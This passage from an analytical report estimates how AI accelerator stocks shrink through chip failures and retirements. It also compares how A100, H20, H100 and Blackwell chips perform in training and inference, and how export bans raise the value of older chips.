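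| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s | Replacements | 0.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s | Replacements | 0.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 used V100s | GPU hardware failures | 0.8% |

The interruption rates can help set an upper limit on permanent failures. If restarting had cleared 73% of the GPU-related interruptions in the Llama 3 run, as it did for failures in the 256-GPU study, the remaining 27% would equal 2.5% to 3% of the GPUs a year. Some of those would have needed only a reset or a new cable, so the permanent failure rate was probably lower.

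Probably 0.5% to 3% of modern accelerators fail permanently each year during their first five years, and most likely 1% to 2%. This range is a judgement, because no company has published the number of permanent failures in a large AI fleet. It assumes adequate cooling and no serious manufacturing defect. Titan's older cards failed at a higher rate, and another bad batch could too. For chips that draw 700 watts or more, there is too little evidence to give a range after year five.

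If an embargoed country starts with 100,000 new A100s, the range implies that 86,000 to 97,500 still work after five years. Those chips equal 27,000 to 30,700 H100e, compared with about 15,800 if chips last five years on average, as Epoch AI assumed.

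## Whether limited power makes companies retire working chips

If only 1% to 2% of accelerators fail each year, stocks could shrink far more from companies switching off working chips than from failures. The most likely reason to switch them off is limited electricity. If a data center's owner can't get a bigger grid connection, every A100 it keeps running uses power that could run a faster chip.

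Whether an old chip is worth keeping depends on what its owner is short of. When power or floor space is scarce, keeping the chip means giving up the extra work a newer one would do with the same power or space. When chips are scarce, the old chip doesn't take the place of a newer one, so it is worth running as long as its output is worth more than its electricity and upkeep. What is scarce can also change over time. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has named chips, power and lasers as possible limits, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*.

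### A full 100-megawatt site

Suppose a company has 100 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment, with a separate supply for cooling. Each accelerator's share of that power also has to run the server around it, network switches and storage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 812.5 watts per A100, 1,275 per H100, 1,833 per GB200 and 1,944 per GB300, and adds about 14% for the other equipment. The GB200 and GB300 are the versions of the B200 and B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. Each counts as about 2.53 H100e, slightly more than the standalone chips.

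| Chip | Watts per chip, with server and network | Chips in 100 MW | Computing power (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 | 108,000 | 34,000 | 216,000 |
| H100 | 1,454 | 68,800 | 68,800 | 230,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 47,900 | 121,000 | 383,000 |
| GB300 | 2,216 | 45,100 | 114,000 | 361,000 |

Replacing a site full of A100s with GB200s multiplies its computing power by about 3.6, while replacing H100s multiplies it by about 1.8. An A100 supplies 0.32 H100e using power that could supply 1.12 with GB200s, so a company that keeps it gives up 0.8 H100e. A company that keeps an H100 gives up almost as much, 0.76 H100e, because each H100 uses more power than an A100.

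If cooling also had to share the 100 MW, every number in the last three columns would fall by the same proportion, so the relative gains from replacement would not change. The gains are smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth. Replacing A100s with H100s doubles the site's arithmetic speed but raises its memory bandwidth by only 7%, so a company that mostly generates text has much less reason to replace its chips.

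Google gives up even more performance per watt by keeping its oldest chips. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Ironwood's peak performance per watt is 30 times that of the TPU v2 and six times that of the TPU v5p.

Replacement also has to pay for the new chips. Let *p* be the price of an H100e-hour, *e* a chip's speed in H100e, *w* its power draw including the equipment around it, and *c* the hourly cost of buying the new chip. At a full site, replacement pays if:

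(*w*_old ÷ *w*_new) × (*p* × *e*_new − *c*) > *p* × *e*_old

The site uses 100 MW either way, so electricity doesn't affect the comparison. A GB200 with its share of the rack and network typically costs less than $50,000, according to Epoch AI. Spread over five years, $50,000 is $1.14 an hour. At that cost, and if the company sells every hour, replacing an A100 is profitable when an H100e-hour sells for more than about 63 cents, and replacing an H100 is profitable above about $1.04. Interest on the purchase would raise both thresholds.

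SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that an H100 rented for about $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. At that price, a company already using all of its site's power should have replaced even its H100s, provided it could get the new chips. High rental prices therefore don't necessarily keep old chips in use, because they also raise the value of each hour on the faster chips that could replace them.

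The formula doesn't account for converting the site. If the work takes three months and the site is shut down throughout, the company loses 102,000 H100e-months of computing from its A100s. The new chips make up for that in about five weeks. If the company is replacing H100s, it loses more computing during the work and gains less afterward, so recovery takes about four months. A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 132 kilowatts, as much as 20 eight-chip A100 servers, and an older building may not have the wiring or cooling for it.

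Some researchers favor rapid replacement anyway. *CEO-DC* (2025), a paper on the carbon footprint of data centers, cites a recommendation to upgrade GPUs every two years because GPU energy efficiency for inference doubles every three years.

### A site with power to spare

Now suppose that the owner of a 100 MW site has 50,000 A100s and 20,000 H100s and can't buy anything newer. The chips and the equipment around them draw about 75 MW and supply 35,800 H100e. Switching off the A100s would reduce the site's computing power by 44% and free 46 MW that nothing else could use. It would save about $32 million a year in electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the owner couldn't spend that money on better chips.

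This owner should retire working chips only if power becomes much scarcer. If the supply fell to 60 MW, the owner could switch off 16,600 A100s and lose 5,200 H100e, about 15% of the total. Switching off H100s instead would lose twice as much computing power. The owner could store the idle A100s and use them to replace others that fail.

Most companies are between these two cases, because they can buy new chips but not as many as they want. If the company with 108,000 A100s at a full site receives only 10,000 GB200s, it needs to remove about 22,600 A100s to make room. The rest should stay until more new chips arrive. If the company has an empty building elsewhere, it can put the new chips there and keep all the A100s running.

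### How analysts estimate corporate stocks

Companies rarely publish how many chips they have removed, so any deduction for retired chips has to start from an outside estimate of the companies' stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

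Epoch AI bases its estimates for these five companies, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers, mainly on sales. Nvidia has said its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft's share at about 21% and Meta's at about 11%. It then checks the shares against the companies' spending on buildings and equipment. It converts the revenue into a number of chips and adds 3% to 6%, because big customers probably pay less per chip. It attributes all of Google's TPUs through 2025 to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon.

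AI developers need a separate estimate because many of them rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | H100e in use (millions) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
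| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Capacity of its data centers |

For Google and Meta, Epoch AI first deducts chips that are not yet running. It estimates that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were in operation at the end of 2025. The rest were not running because of installation delays. A deduction for old chips would have to be very large to reduce the totals by as much.

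### Why sales and power figures treat old chips differently

Estimating compute stocks from sales leaves a chip in the total until someone subtracts it, whereas estimating them from power means working out which chips could be using the electricity available on a given date.

Suppose the company with the full 100 MW site replaces all its A100s with GB200s. Its purchases now add up to 155,000 H100e, but only 121,000 are running, so a sales count that misses the retirement is 28% too high. The site still uses 100 MW, so its power use doesn't show the upgrade. An analyst who estimates compute from power will get the right answer if she assumes the site contains GB200s, but only 34,000 H100e if she assumes the A100s are still there.

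Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute could be too low if OpenAI's suppliers have retired old chips to free up power for new ones. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI matches each year's added power to the chips Nvidia was selling around then. It assumes the older chips stay in use, since OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts. On this basis, the 2023 fleet comes to about 103,000 H100e. If suppliers had since filled that 0.2 GW with GB200s, it would provide about 242,000 H100e, and OpenAI's total would be 8% higher than estimated.

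A second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100e, compared with 1.74 million for the first. This agreement gives some support to the first estimate, but both are too uncertain for the comparison to detect an error of 8%.

Epoch AI rarely assumes explicitly that a company retired chips, but it does for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs and 10 MW at the end of 2022, and 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW a year later. Epoch AI assumes that during 2023 CoreWeave retired about half of its original GPUs, which were a mixture of older and weaker models. This would have freed 5 MW, leaving 65 MW for new H100s, enough for 44,200 of them.

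CoreWeave's figures support the assumption that it retired half of its old GPUs. At Epoch AI's 1,472 watts per H100, the 70 MW would have held about 57,800 GPUs if CoreWeave had retired none of the old ones, and 47,600 if it had retired them all. Retiring half gives about 52,700, close to the 53,000 that CoreWeave reported. The match depends on the wattage, which Epoch AI worked out from the next year's data. But even if CoreWeave retired all or none of the old GPUs, the number of H100s would change by only 3,400 either way, less than half a percent of the 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave was running by the end of 2025.

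### What cloud companies have switched off

Microsoft has published some of the clearest evidence of chip retirement. In August 2023 it withdrew its cloud machines based on Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40, the oldest of which it had launched in 2016. Its stated reasons were that more powerful GPUs had become available and that it wanted to keep the service reliable. It also pointed out that a faster chip can lower a customer's total cost even at a higher hourly price, because the job finishes sooner.

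Microsoft next scheduled its NCv3 machines, which use Nvidia's V100 chip, for retirement on September 30, 2025, about eight years after the chip's release. It extended the date in eight regions, to June 30, 2026 at the latest. The retirement notice explicitly excludes Microsoft's A100 and H100 machines.

Withdrawing a cloud product doesn't prove that every chip behind it was shut down. According to Microsoft's *Retired Azure VM size series*, newer hardware replaces the old, as the rule for a full site would predict. But the old chips may go to another owner. The second-hand V100s that Cao and colleagues ran for a year must have come from someone else's servers.

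The public statements about A100s all suggest keeping them. Garman's claim that AWS had never retired an A100 server is weaker in Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer*, which excepts servers that broke down or reached the end of their life, and a company can decide for itself when a server's life is over. Constellation Research also wrote that AWS had never sold out of A100s, while Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) says they were completely sold out. Fintool's version fits better with Garman's point that customers still wanted old chips.

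CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee described very strong demand for chips as old as the A100, according to PC Gamer. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029* reports that CoreWeave has committed to using A100s until 2029, nine years after their release. CoreWeave has an interest in saying that its older chips are still useful, because investors worry about how long its chips will earn money. Even so, nobody appears to have announced a mass retirement of A100s.

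It is harder to tell whether Google retires working chips. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, including engineers then at Google, describes dramatic shifts over a few years in the mix of chips Google uses for its internal work, with several generations running together. The mix could shift without any retirements, because each delivery of new chips reduces the older ones' share.

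### Rental prices in 2026

If owners were eager to get rid of H100s, the chips should have been cheap and easy to rent. That seemed likely until late 2025. The price of a one-year contract fell from between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour in early 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Many people in the industry expected prices to fall further as Blackwell chips arrived.

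The price of renting an H100 rose almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October to $2.35 in March. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for coding agents, video generation and open models, and to higher memory prices, which made new servers more expensive. On-demand H100s, which customers rent without a long contract, sold out in February and were still unavailable in April. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s had none available. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

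SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines prices from many sellers, however, stayed at about $2.80 from November to March. The contract prices are probably a better guide to the shortage. SemiAnalysis notes that providers change their posted on-demand prices only occasionally, so a shortage first affects how many chips are available.

Later figures suggest that demand for these chips held up through the year. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median posted price for three groups of GPUs. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for models from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. The newest group's median rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the oldest group's fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The models and sellers in each group change from month to month, so the medians don't track any single chip's price.

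The three largest cloud companies still offered A100s in June 2026. *Cheapest A100 rental per hour* (2026) lists the 80 GB version at $3.43 an hour from AWS, $3.67 from Microsoft and $5.07 from Google, and a 40 GB version at 58 cents on a marketplace. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an A100 and the equipment around it use less than 10 cents of electricity an hour. Even the cheapest seller therefore had good reason to keep the chip running, unless a better one was available to replace it.

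Better chips were often unavailable in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that new Blackwell orders had waiting times into June or July, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Many owners who wanted to replace their H100s would have had to wait, while customers competed for the old chips.

SpaceX, for example, had newer chips for its own models but rented out its older Colossus 1 site rather than emptying it. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1's roughly 200,000 Hopper chips had come into service between September 2024 and early 2025.

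Demand in 2026 almost certainly led some owners to keep H100s they would otherwise have replaced. It explains the A100s less well because, if Garman's account is right, AWS had also kept those through the years of falling prices, when the chips still earned more than they cost to run. The shortage didn't stop Microsoft from retiring its V100 machines, whose last scheduled retirements came in the middle of it.

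### Which totals need a deduction

Epoch AI's figures for companies need almost no reduction to account for retired V100s and older chips, because its Nvidia sales data starts in 2022 and leaves out most of those chips.

A100s could matter a little more. Epoch AI estimates that chips of that generation amounted to about 830,000 H100e. If owners had switched them all off by the end of 2025, the world total of roughly 20 million H100e would have been about 4% too high. If the total has since grown to 50 million, the error would now be under 2%. Roughly the same limits apply to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle if their purchases followed the market, and the evidence suggests that almost nothing should be deducted for their A100s.

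The electricity those chips use could power newer chips with more total computing power. If they were all A100s, they and the equipment around them would draw about 2.4 GW. GB200s using the same power would supply nearly 3 million H100e, or 15% of the world total at the end of 2025. If grid connections become the main limit on growth, owners will have a strong reason to replace their A100s, and their compute stocks will grow.

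Epoch AI's total for CoreWeave already allows for chips the company has probably retired, so it needs no further deduction. SpaceX's oldest large site opened only in September 2024. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their compute, are based on power capacity, so any unnoticed replacement of old chips would be a reason to raise those estimates.

A large deduction makes sense for a company that can't expand its power supply but keeps buying chips. If it has filled a site with GB200s to replace older chips, an analyst should deduct 22% of its total purchases if theSite previously held A100s, or 36% if it held H100s. Smaller cloud companies with a single site are the most likely to be in this position, and an analyst would need to ask them what they removed. A company that still runs all its old chips needs no deduction for retirement, even if they are all A100s.

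Retiring H100s will be a bigger test. The roughly 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025 were a fifth of the world's computing power at the time. If their owners switched them all off at the end of 2028, the world would lose about 1.3% of its computing power, assuming the total is about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year from the start of 2027, the loss would be about 3.6%.

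## What the A100 and H20 can still do

An owner deciding whether to keep an old chip needs to know how well it does a particular job. Totals in H100-equivalents count an A100 as 0.32 H100s and an H20 as 0.15, which is a reasonable guide to their value for training. For generating text, an A100 is worth about 0.6 H100s, and an H20 can be worth more than one.

### Operations per byte

A chip has to read numbers from its memory before it can calculate with them. Whether reading or arithmetic slows it down depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the job performs for each byte read. Every chip has a break-even point:

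break-even intensity = peak operations per second ÷ memory bandwidth

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so its break-even point is about 590 operations per byte. Workloads that do fewer operations per byte are limited by memory bandwidth, and those that do more are limited by arithmetic speed. The break-even point is about 310 for an A100 and 74 for an H20.

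During prefill, the chip reads each parameter and applies it to all the tokens in the prompt. An 8-bit parameter is one byte, and applying it to a token takes one multiplication and one addition. A prompt of 8,000 tokens therefore requires about 16,000 operations per byte read, far above the break-even point of any of these chips. Arithmetic speed is then the limit, and the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the H100.

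When a chip generates text for a single user, it performs only two operations per byte it reads from memory. The H100's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the H20 generates text 19% faster than the H100 because it reads its memory faster.

Companies that serve many users avoid this waste by batching, which means generating the next token for many requests at once. Each parameter the chip reads then serves the whole batch, so a batch of *B* requests involves 2*B* operations per byte. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 requests and the H100 at about 295. The table shows the most tokens per second that each chip could generate with a 30-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits:

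| Requests at once | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 112 | 133 |
| 32 | 2,100 | 3,600 | 4,300 |
| 64 | 4,300 | 7,100 | 4,900 |
| 256 | 10,400 | 28,600 | 4,900 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 requests and generates nearly six times as much text at 256. Real systems fall short of these ceilings. The A100's last figure applies only if the model works with 8-bit integers. The A100 can't calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range of values. If the model needs floating-point arithmetic, the A100 has to use 16-bit numbers, which halves its ceiling to 5,200.

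### Long conversations

The table leaves out the memory that each request needs for its KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that the chip has to read a request's entire cache again for every new token. Batching doesn't reduce this reading, because each request has its own cache.

Suppose each request has a 1 GB cache. After loading the 30 GB model, an H100 has room for 50 requests and an H20 for 66. At those batch sizes, memory bandwidth limits both chips. The H20 generates about 2,750 tokens per second, 31% more than the H100's rate of about 2,090. An A100 generates 1,250.

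The H20's extra memory matters more with a larger model. A 70 GB model leaves room for 10 such requests on an H100 and 26 on an H20, which makes the H20 2.6 times as productive. But if the owner spreads the model across eight linked chips, the H100s have room for 570 requests and the H20s for 698. Batches that large exceed what the H20s' arithmetic units can handle, so the H20s produce only 71% as much text as the H100s.

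Most requests combine reading and generating. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 393 recorded sessions with coding agents. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the median output was 413. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so it is already cached. Even if 95% is cached, the chip must process 4,400 new tokens to generate 413.

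Applying those numbers to the 30 GB model gives each chip's output as a share of an H100's:

| Job | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts only | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Agent request, 4,400 new input tokens | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Agent request, 880 new input tokens | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Generating text only | 0.60 | 1.31 |

In the third row, 99% of the input is already in the cache, up from 95%. That increase alone puts the H20 ahead of the A100.

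A holder with both chips can divide the work between them. Large providers already run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, a method called disaggregation. If one A100 and one H20 each handle whole agent requests with 4,400 new tokens, together they complete about 2.3 requests a second. If the A100 does only prefill, and the H20 does all the decoding and the remaining prefill, they complete about 3.0. This ignores the time needed to move caches between the chips, but the 30% gain leaves some margin for it. A compute total that gives each chip a fixed weight cannot include this gain.

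### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced a separate conversion rate for inference in November 2026. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index keeps the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity in GB300s. It models how many requests a chip serves at once, how fast each user receives tokens and how many tokens the chip generates in total.

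On the index, one GB300 equals about 25 H100s for agentic work, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as fast. A stock of 100,000 H100s is therefore equivalent to about 40,000 GB300s in 8-bit arithmetic speed but only about 4,000 on the index.

The 25-fold improvement comes from several smaller ones that reinforce each other. The B300, the standalone version of the GB300, has 3.4 times the H100's memory and 2.4 times its bandwidth. More memory allows larger batches, which make better use of the arithmetic units. Links between chips also increase capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in a rack of 72 has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, though both use the same silicon.

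Together, these changes make the world's agentic inference capacity grow faster than its computing power. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing power. The stock that existed at the start of the year therefore made up 22% of total capacity by the end of it, and 38% of total computing power. If both rates lasted two years, those shares would be 5% and 15%.

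H100-equivalents therefore overstate the share of the world's agent capacity that holders of old chips have. Correcting for this doesn't count obsolescence twice, because the index measures work, not price. The 25-fold figure does not apply to training or to small models that fit easily on one chip.

### Hopper against Blackwell

Measured comparisons vary even more than these estimates, partly because any chip can trade total output for speed per user. Nexithon Technologies reports that a rack of Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, generated 804 tokens per second with five simultaneous requests, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, the rack generated 48,929 tokens per second, but each user received only 32, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

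InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, measures output at different speeds per user. Patel and colleagues compared H100s with GB200s in racks of 72, using a large DeepSeek model. At 75 tokens per second per user, each GB200 generated up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100. Each GB300 generated up to 65 times as many as an H100 when both chips used 8-bit numbers, and 100 times as many when the GB300s used 4-bit numbers, which H100s can store but not calculate with directly.

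The models' design makes these gaps so large. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. It sends each token to a few of its many "experts", small sub-networks that specialize during training. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the chips must read almost the entire model, but each expert processes only a fraction of the batch. To reach the same arithmetic intensity as a model that uses every parameter for every token, it needs a batch about 33 times as large. Seventy-two linked chips can divide the experts among themselves and share one very large batch. Eight H100s have too little memory for that, and sending tokens between servers is much slower.

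The links between chips also affect output within the Blackwell generation. At 60 tokens per second per user, a GB200 in a rack generated almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage nearly disappeared, because providers have to use small batches to reach that speed, and a small batch can run on eight chips.

Other benchmarks measure how many agents a system can support. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, replays coding sessions and adds agents until the system misses targets for response time and output speed. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that GB300s performed 20 times as well as Hopper chips in this test. In Nvidia's own AgentX results, a GB300 rack did up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

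| Source | Newer chip against older | Measure | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | GB200 rack against H100 | Tokens per chip | Up to 55-fold |
| Patel and colleagues | GB300 rack against H100, both 8-bit | Tokens per chip | Up to 65-fold |
| Mujtaba | GB300 against Hopper | Agentic performance | 20-fold |
| Nvidia | GB300 rack against H200 | Work per megawatt | Up to 15-fold |
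| Quilici and colleagues | B300 against H100, Qwen3.5 | Performance per dollar | 12-fold |
| Quilici and colleagues | B200 against H200, few users | Performance per dollar | Roughly equal |

The last row comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. H200s gave about as much performance for the money as B200s when there were few simultaneous users, but with many users the H200s ran out of memory for the caches. They could move caches to the server's ordinary memory, but fetching them back caused unreasonable delays.

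The Institute for Progress (IFP) rated Hopper chips more favorably in December 2025. It estimated that H200s perform nearly as well per dollar as Blackwells for many kinds of inference, but up to five times worse for large models that have to respond quickly. The 12-fold result for Qwen3.5 is outside that range, but it concerns the H100, which has a little over half the H200's memory. Nvidia's advertised 30-fold advantage for the GB200 fell to fivefold when each user received only four tokens per second, which is too slow for a chatbot but fast enough for summarizing a million documents overnight. Old chips are therefore at much less of a disadvantage on jobs that don't need quick responses.

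The size of the model can matter more than the age of the chip. Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, takes up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Storing it takes two eight-chip H20 servers or three A100 servers, and serving many conversations at once takes more memory. Even a server with eight of the newer B200s is too small. On the smaller MiniMax M3, with 432 billion parameters, ordinary B200 and B300 servers beat the linked racks on cost.

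Software explains part of the gap. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips performed poorly on Kimi K3 partly because nobody had put much effort into tuning the software for them. On an older DeepSeek model, H200s running Nvidia's software produced no more output than they had four months earlier, while B200s running different software had doubled their output at some speeds. Patel and colleagues think Hopper's software was already close to its limit on that model. Owners of old chips can therefore expect large gains from software tuning on new models that nobody has yet optimized for those chips, but not on familiar ones.

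Extra storage might also help. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius tested a B300 server with 512 active coding sessions. Without extra storage, 60% of the server's prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the same session. Keeping old caches on shared solid-state drives raised its output 3.7-fold, according to Nexithon Technologies. Nobody appears to have published the same test on A100s, but they have less memory, so they would probably lose their caches sooner.

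The next generation will widen the range again. In Nvidia's measurements, Vera Rubin racks did up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as GB300 racks (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). As with the GB200, the maximum probably reflects the conditions that suit the new product best.

### Training on older and downgraded chips

Training processes millions of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed usually limits it and the H20's fast memory helps little. At 16 bits, an A100 is twice as fast as an H20, as the H100-equivalent ratio implies. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 can't use, the H20 performs up to 296 trillion operations per second, close to the A100's 312 trillion at 16 bits. Developers still do some of the work at higher precision, so in practice the A100's lead is somewhat larger.

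The best-documented training run on export-permitted chips is DeepSeek-V3's, from 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company used 2,048 H800s and trained mostly with 8-bit numbers. Pretraining took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 54 days. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

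Each H800 therefore achieved roughly 340 trillion useful operations per second. About 6,400 A100s running at 35% of their 16-bit peak could have finished the job in the same time. The same job would have needed about 13,700 H20s running at the same share of their 8-bit peak as the H800s.

The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so that run is weak evidence about slow chips. A stronger case is Hunyuan-Large, a 52-billion-active-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent. *Whack-a-Chip*, a 2024 paper by Ritwik Gupta and colleagues, reports that Tencent used H20s to power it. Gupta and colleagues took this as evidence that more efficient methods were making export controls less effective. Training the model on H20s is plausible. It learned from about 7 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, and 10,000 H20s running at 35% of their 16-bit peak would need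 about 49 days.

Evidence from the newest models is less clear. IFP found in December 2025 that most recent frontier models had been trained on Hopper chips and knew of none trained on Blackwells, so leading developers everywhere were still using a design from 2022. Chinese developers kept producing strong models in 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but these are poor evidence of what old chips can do because Chinese companies have also had access to newer chips abroad. IFP notes that DeepSeek had used Blackwells through the cloud.

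Training on old chips also costs more. At the late-2025 rental prices IFP collected, an A100 server supplied about half as much arithmetic per dollar as a B300 server when both used 16-bit numbers, and about a quarter as much if the B300s used 8-bit numbers. The A100 server had 94% of the B300 server's memory bandwidth per dollar, but bandwidth helps mainly with generating text. Matching one B300's speed takes several A100s, and connecting them costs extra.

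### How many A100s can replace a B300

At 16-bit precision, a B300 is about 7.2 times as fast as an A100. Whether 7.2 A100s can replace one B300 in training depends on how much time the chips spend exchanging data.

Developers usually keep several copies of the model, each spread over a group of chips, and train each copy on different data. After every step, the groups exchange corrections to the parameters. The two parts of a step take about this long:

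calculation time = 6 × *a* × *P* × *D* ÷ (*N* × *s*)

exchange time = 4 × *P* ÷ (*m* × *w*)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *a* the share of them that each token uses, and *D* the number of tokens in a step. *N* is the number of chips, *s* the speed each one achieves, *m* the number of chips holding each copy of the model, and *w* the speed of each chip's link to other servers. The factor of 4 arises because a 16-bit correction takes two bytes and each chip sends about twice the size of its share.

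Chips can exchange corrections while they calculate, so the exchange costs little until it takes longer than the calculation. That happens when:

*N* = 1.5 × *a* × *D* × *m* × *w* ÷ *s*

Training a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so each copy needs about 320 A100s. With 16 million tokens per step, links of 25 GB per second and 35% utilization, the limit is about 54,000 A100s, which could replace 7,500 B300s. With the 63 million tokens per step that DeepSeek used for most of V3's training, the limit rises to about 210,000, slightly more than China's likely A100 fleet. Developers can't keep raising *D*, because beyond some size a larger batch adds little to what the model learns in each step.

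Mixture-of-experts models require a second exchange, because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. On DeepSeek's H800s, this exchange would have taken about as long as the calculation, so DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, overlapped the exchange with calculation, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. On A100s with links half as fast, the exchange would take twice as long but the calculation at least three times as long, so slower chips are easier to keep supplied with data. A large group of them can therefore train efficiently if its network is good.

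Giving one user a fast response is harder. Suppose a 30 GB model has 60 layers, and chips that share it must exchange results twice per layer. One A100 takes 15 milliseconds to read the model for each token. Eight A100s in one server take 1.9 milliseconds to read it and, if each exchange takes 10 microseconds, 1.2 milliseconds to communicate, so they are almost five times as fast as one. With 64 A100s in eight servers, reading takes only 0.2 milliseconds, but if each exchange takes 30 microseconds, communication takes 3.6 milliseconds and the user waits longer than with eight.

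Linking older chips in larger groups would help, and this is possible to some extent. In 2020, Google joined two eight-chip servers to link 16 A100s. Nvidia once marketed a switch for linking up to 256 Hopper chips, though it now advertises the same switch for groups of eight. IFP thinks Chinese engineers might be able to restore the larger groups. Without larger groups, the owner of 64 A100s can serve more users by running eight separate copies of the model, but can't give any one user the speed of a newer chip.

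## Why older chips gain value where the newest are banned

A chip is worth roughly what its owner would otherwise have to pay to get the same work done. Where B300s are on sale, the owner of an A100 compares it with a B300, and it looks like poor value. Where they are banned, the owner compares it with whatever else is available:

hourly value of an old chip = its speed × hourly cost per H100e of the best alternative − its running cost

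Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at about $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best accelerator of 2026, which is half as fast as an H100. Spread over five years, those prices come to 40 cents per H100e-hour for the B300 and 90 cents for the Ascend. Before electricity costs, an A100 saves its owner 13 cents an hour if B300s are available, and 28 cents if the Ascend is the best alternative. An owner who can't get either chip would have to turn work away without the A100, so the A100 is worth what customers would pay for that work, which is 79 cents an hour at a price of $2.50 per H100e-hour.

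The A100 performs the same operations in all three cases. The extra 15 to 66 cents is its scarcity value, which comes entirely from the lack of substitutes. A ban creates this value inside the restricted country, while newer chips keep lowering the A100's value elsewhere. The scarcity value disappears if the ban ends, so a Chinese company that owns many old chips can lose money when the US relaxes its rules.

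### What the United States allows

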